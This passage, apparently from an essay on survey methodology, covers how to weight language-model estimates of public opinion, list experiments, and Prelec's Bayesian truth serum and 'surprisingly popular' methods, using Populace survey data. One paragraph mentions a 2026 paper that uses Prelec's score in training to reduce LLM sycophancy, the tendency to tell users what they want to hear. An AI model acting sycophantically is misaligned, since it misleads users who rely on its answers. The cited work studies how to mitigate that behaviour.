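The model's estimate may be worth far fewer than 25 respondents as a guide to private opinion. If the model tracks survey opinion, the survey is 15 points too high, and the model is typically off by another 7 points, its estimate is worth only about 7 respondents. A researcher who treats it as 25 would get a combined estimate with a typical error of about 5 points, compared with 4.5 if she ignored the model. To choose the right weight, she first has to compare the model with private measures on similar questions.

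A researcher cannot measure the gap between direct answers and list estimates on one topic and use it to correct another. In Populace's data, support for school choice was 67% in direct answers and 79% in the list estimate. For closing the border, direct support was 19 points above the list estimate. A correction based on the border question would lower the school choice estimate, moving it further from 79%.

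### Prelec's methods

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, introduced in 2004, gives people a reason to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of others will give each answer. Part of the person's score is

log₂(actual share giving the same answer / average predicted share).

Suppose 30% of people admit to breaking a rule, while the average prediction, calculated as a geometric mean, is 20%. Admitting it then scores log₂(30/20), or 0.58, while denying it scores log₂(70/80), or −0.19. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

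The method relies on people treating their own opinions as evidence about what others think. Someone who has secretly lost their faith will probably estimate that loss of faith is more common than believers estimate it to be. They will therefore expect other people to underestimate it, so a candid answer gives them the best expected score.

This method works only if people start with the same general beliefs about the population, and those who share an opinion draw the same conclusions from holding it. They must also expect others to answer honestly and care more about their score than about any risk of being candid. A small payment might outweigh mild embarrassment but not the threat of prison, and unlike a list experiment, the method does not hide anyone's answer. The population must also be large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the necessary size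 depends on people's starting beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know.

That paper describes a trial that uses Prelec's score in training language models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The trial scores 64 responses together. It aims to change the model's own answers, so it doesn't test whether the method can recover a population's private opinion.

Prelec and other researchers later proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer can therefore get more votes than people predict, even if it loses. For opinions, the same comparison might reveal a view that is more common than it seems, but only if people report their own views honestly.

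Populace's survey suggests how this could go wrong, because second-order beliefs can evidently contain the same distortion as direct answers. For trust in the government, the direct answer was 22%, the list estimate was 4%, and perceived majority opinion was 20%. For confidence in the Supreme Court, the figures were 36%, 21% and 33%. In both cases, direct answers were slightly above perceived opinion, so trust would look a little more popular than expected, although the list estimates suggest it is much less popular than people say. Perceived majority opinion is not quite the percentage prediction that Prelec's methods require.

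In Prelec's theory, each person contributes information from their own life, so simulated respondents are a poor substitute for real ones. A thousand respondents simulated by one model all draw on the same training. Bang and colleagues found that different models make much the same mistakes, so using several helps little. A better approach would be to give a model real people's answers and their guesses about others' answers, then check whether its estimate moves toward the result of a list experiment it has never seen.
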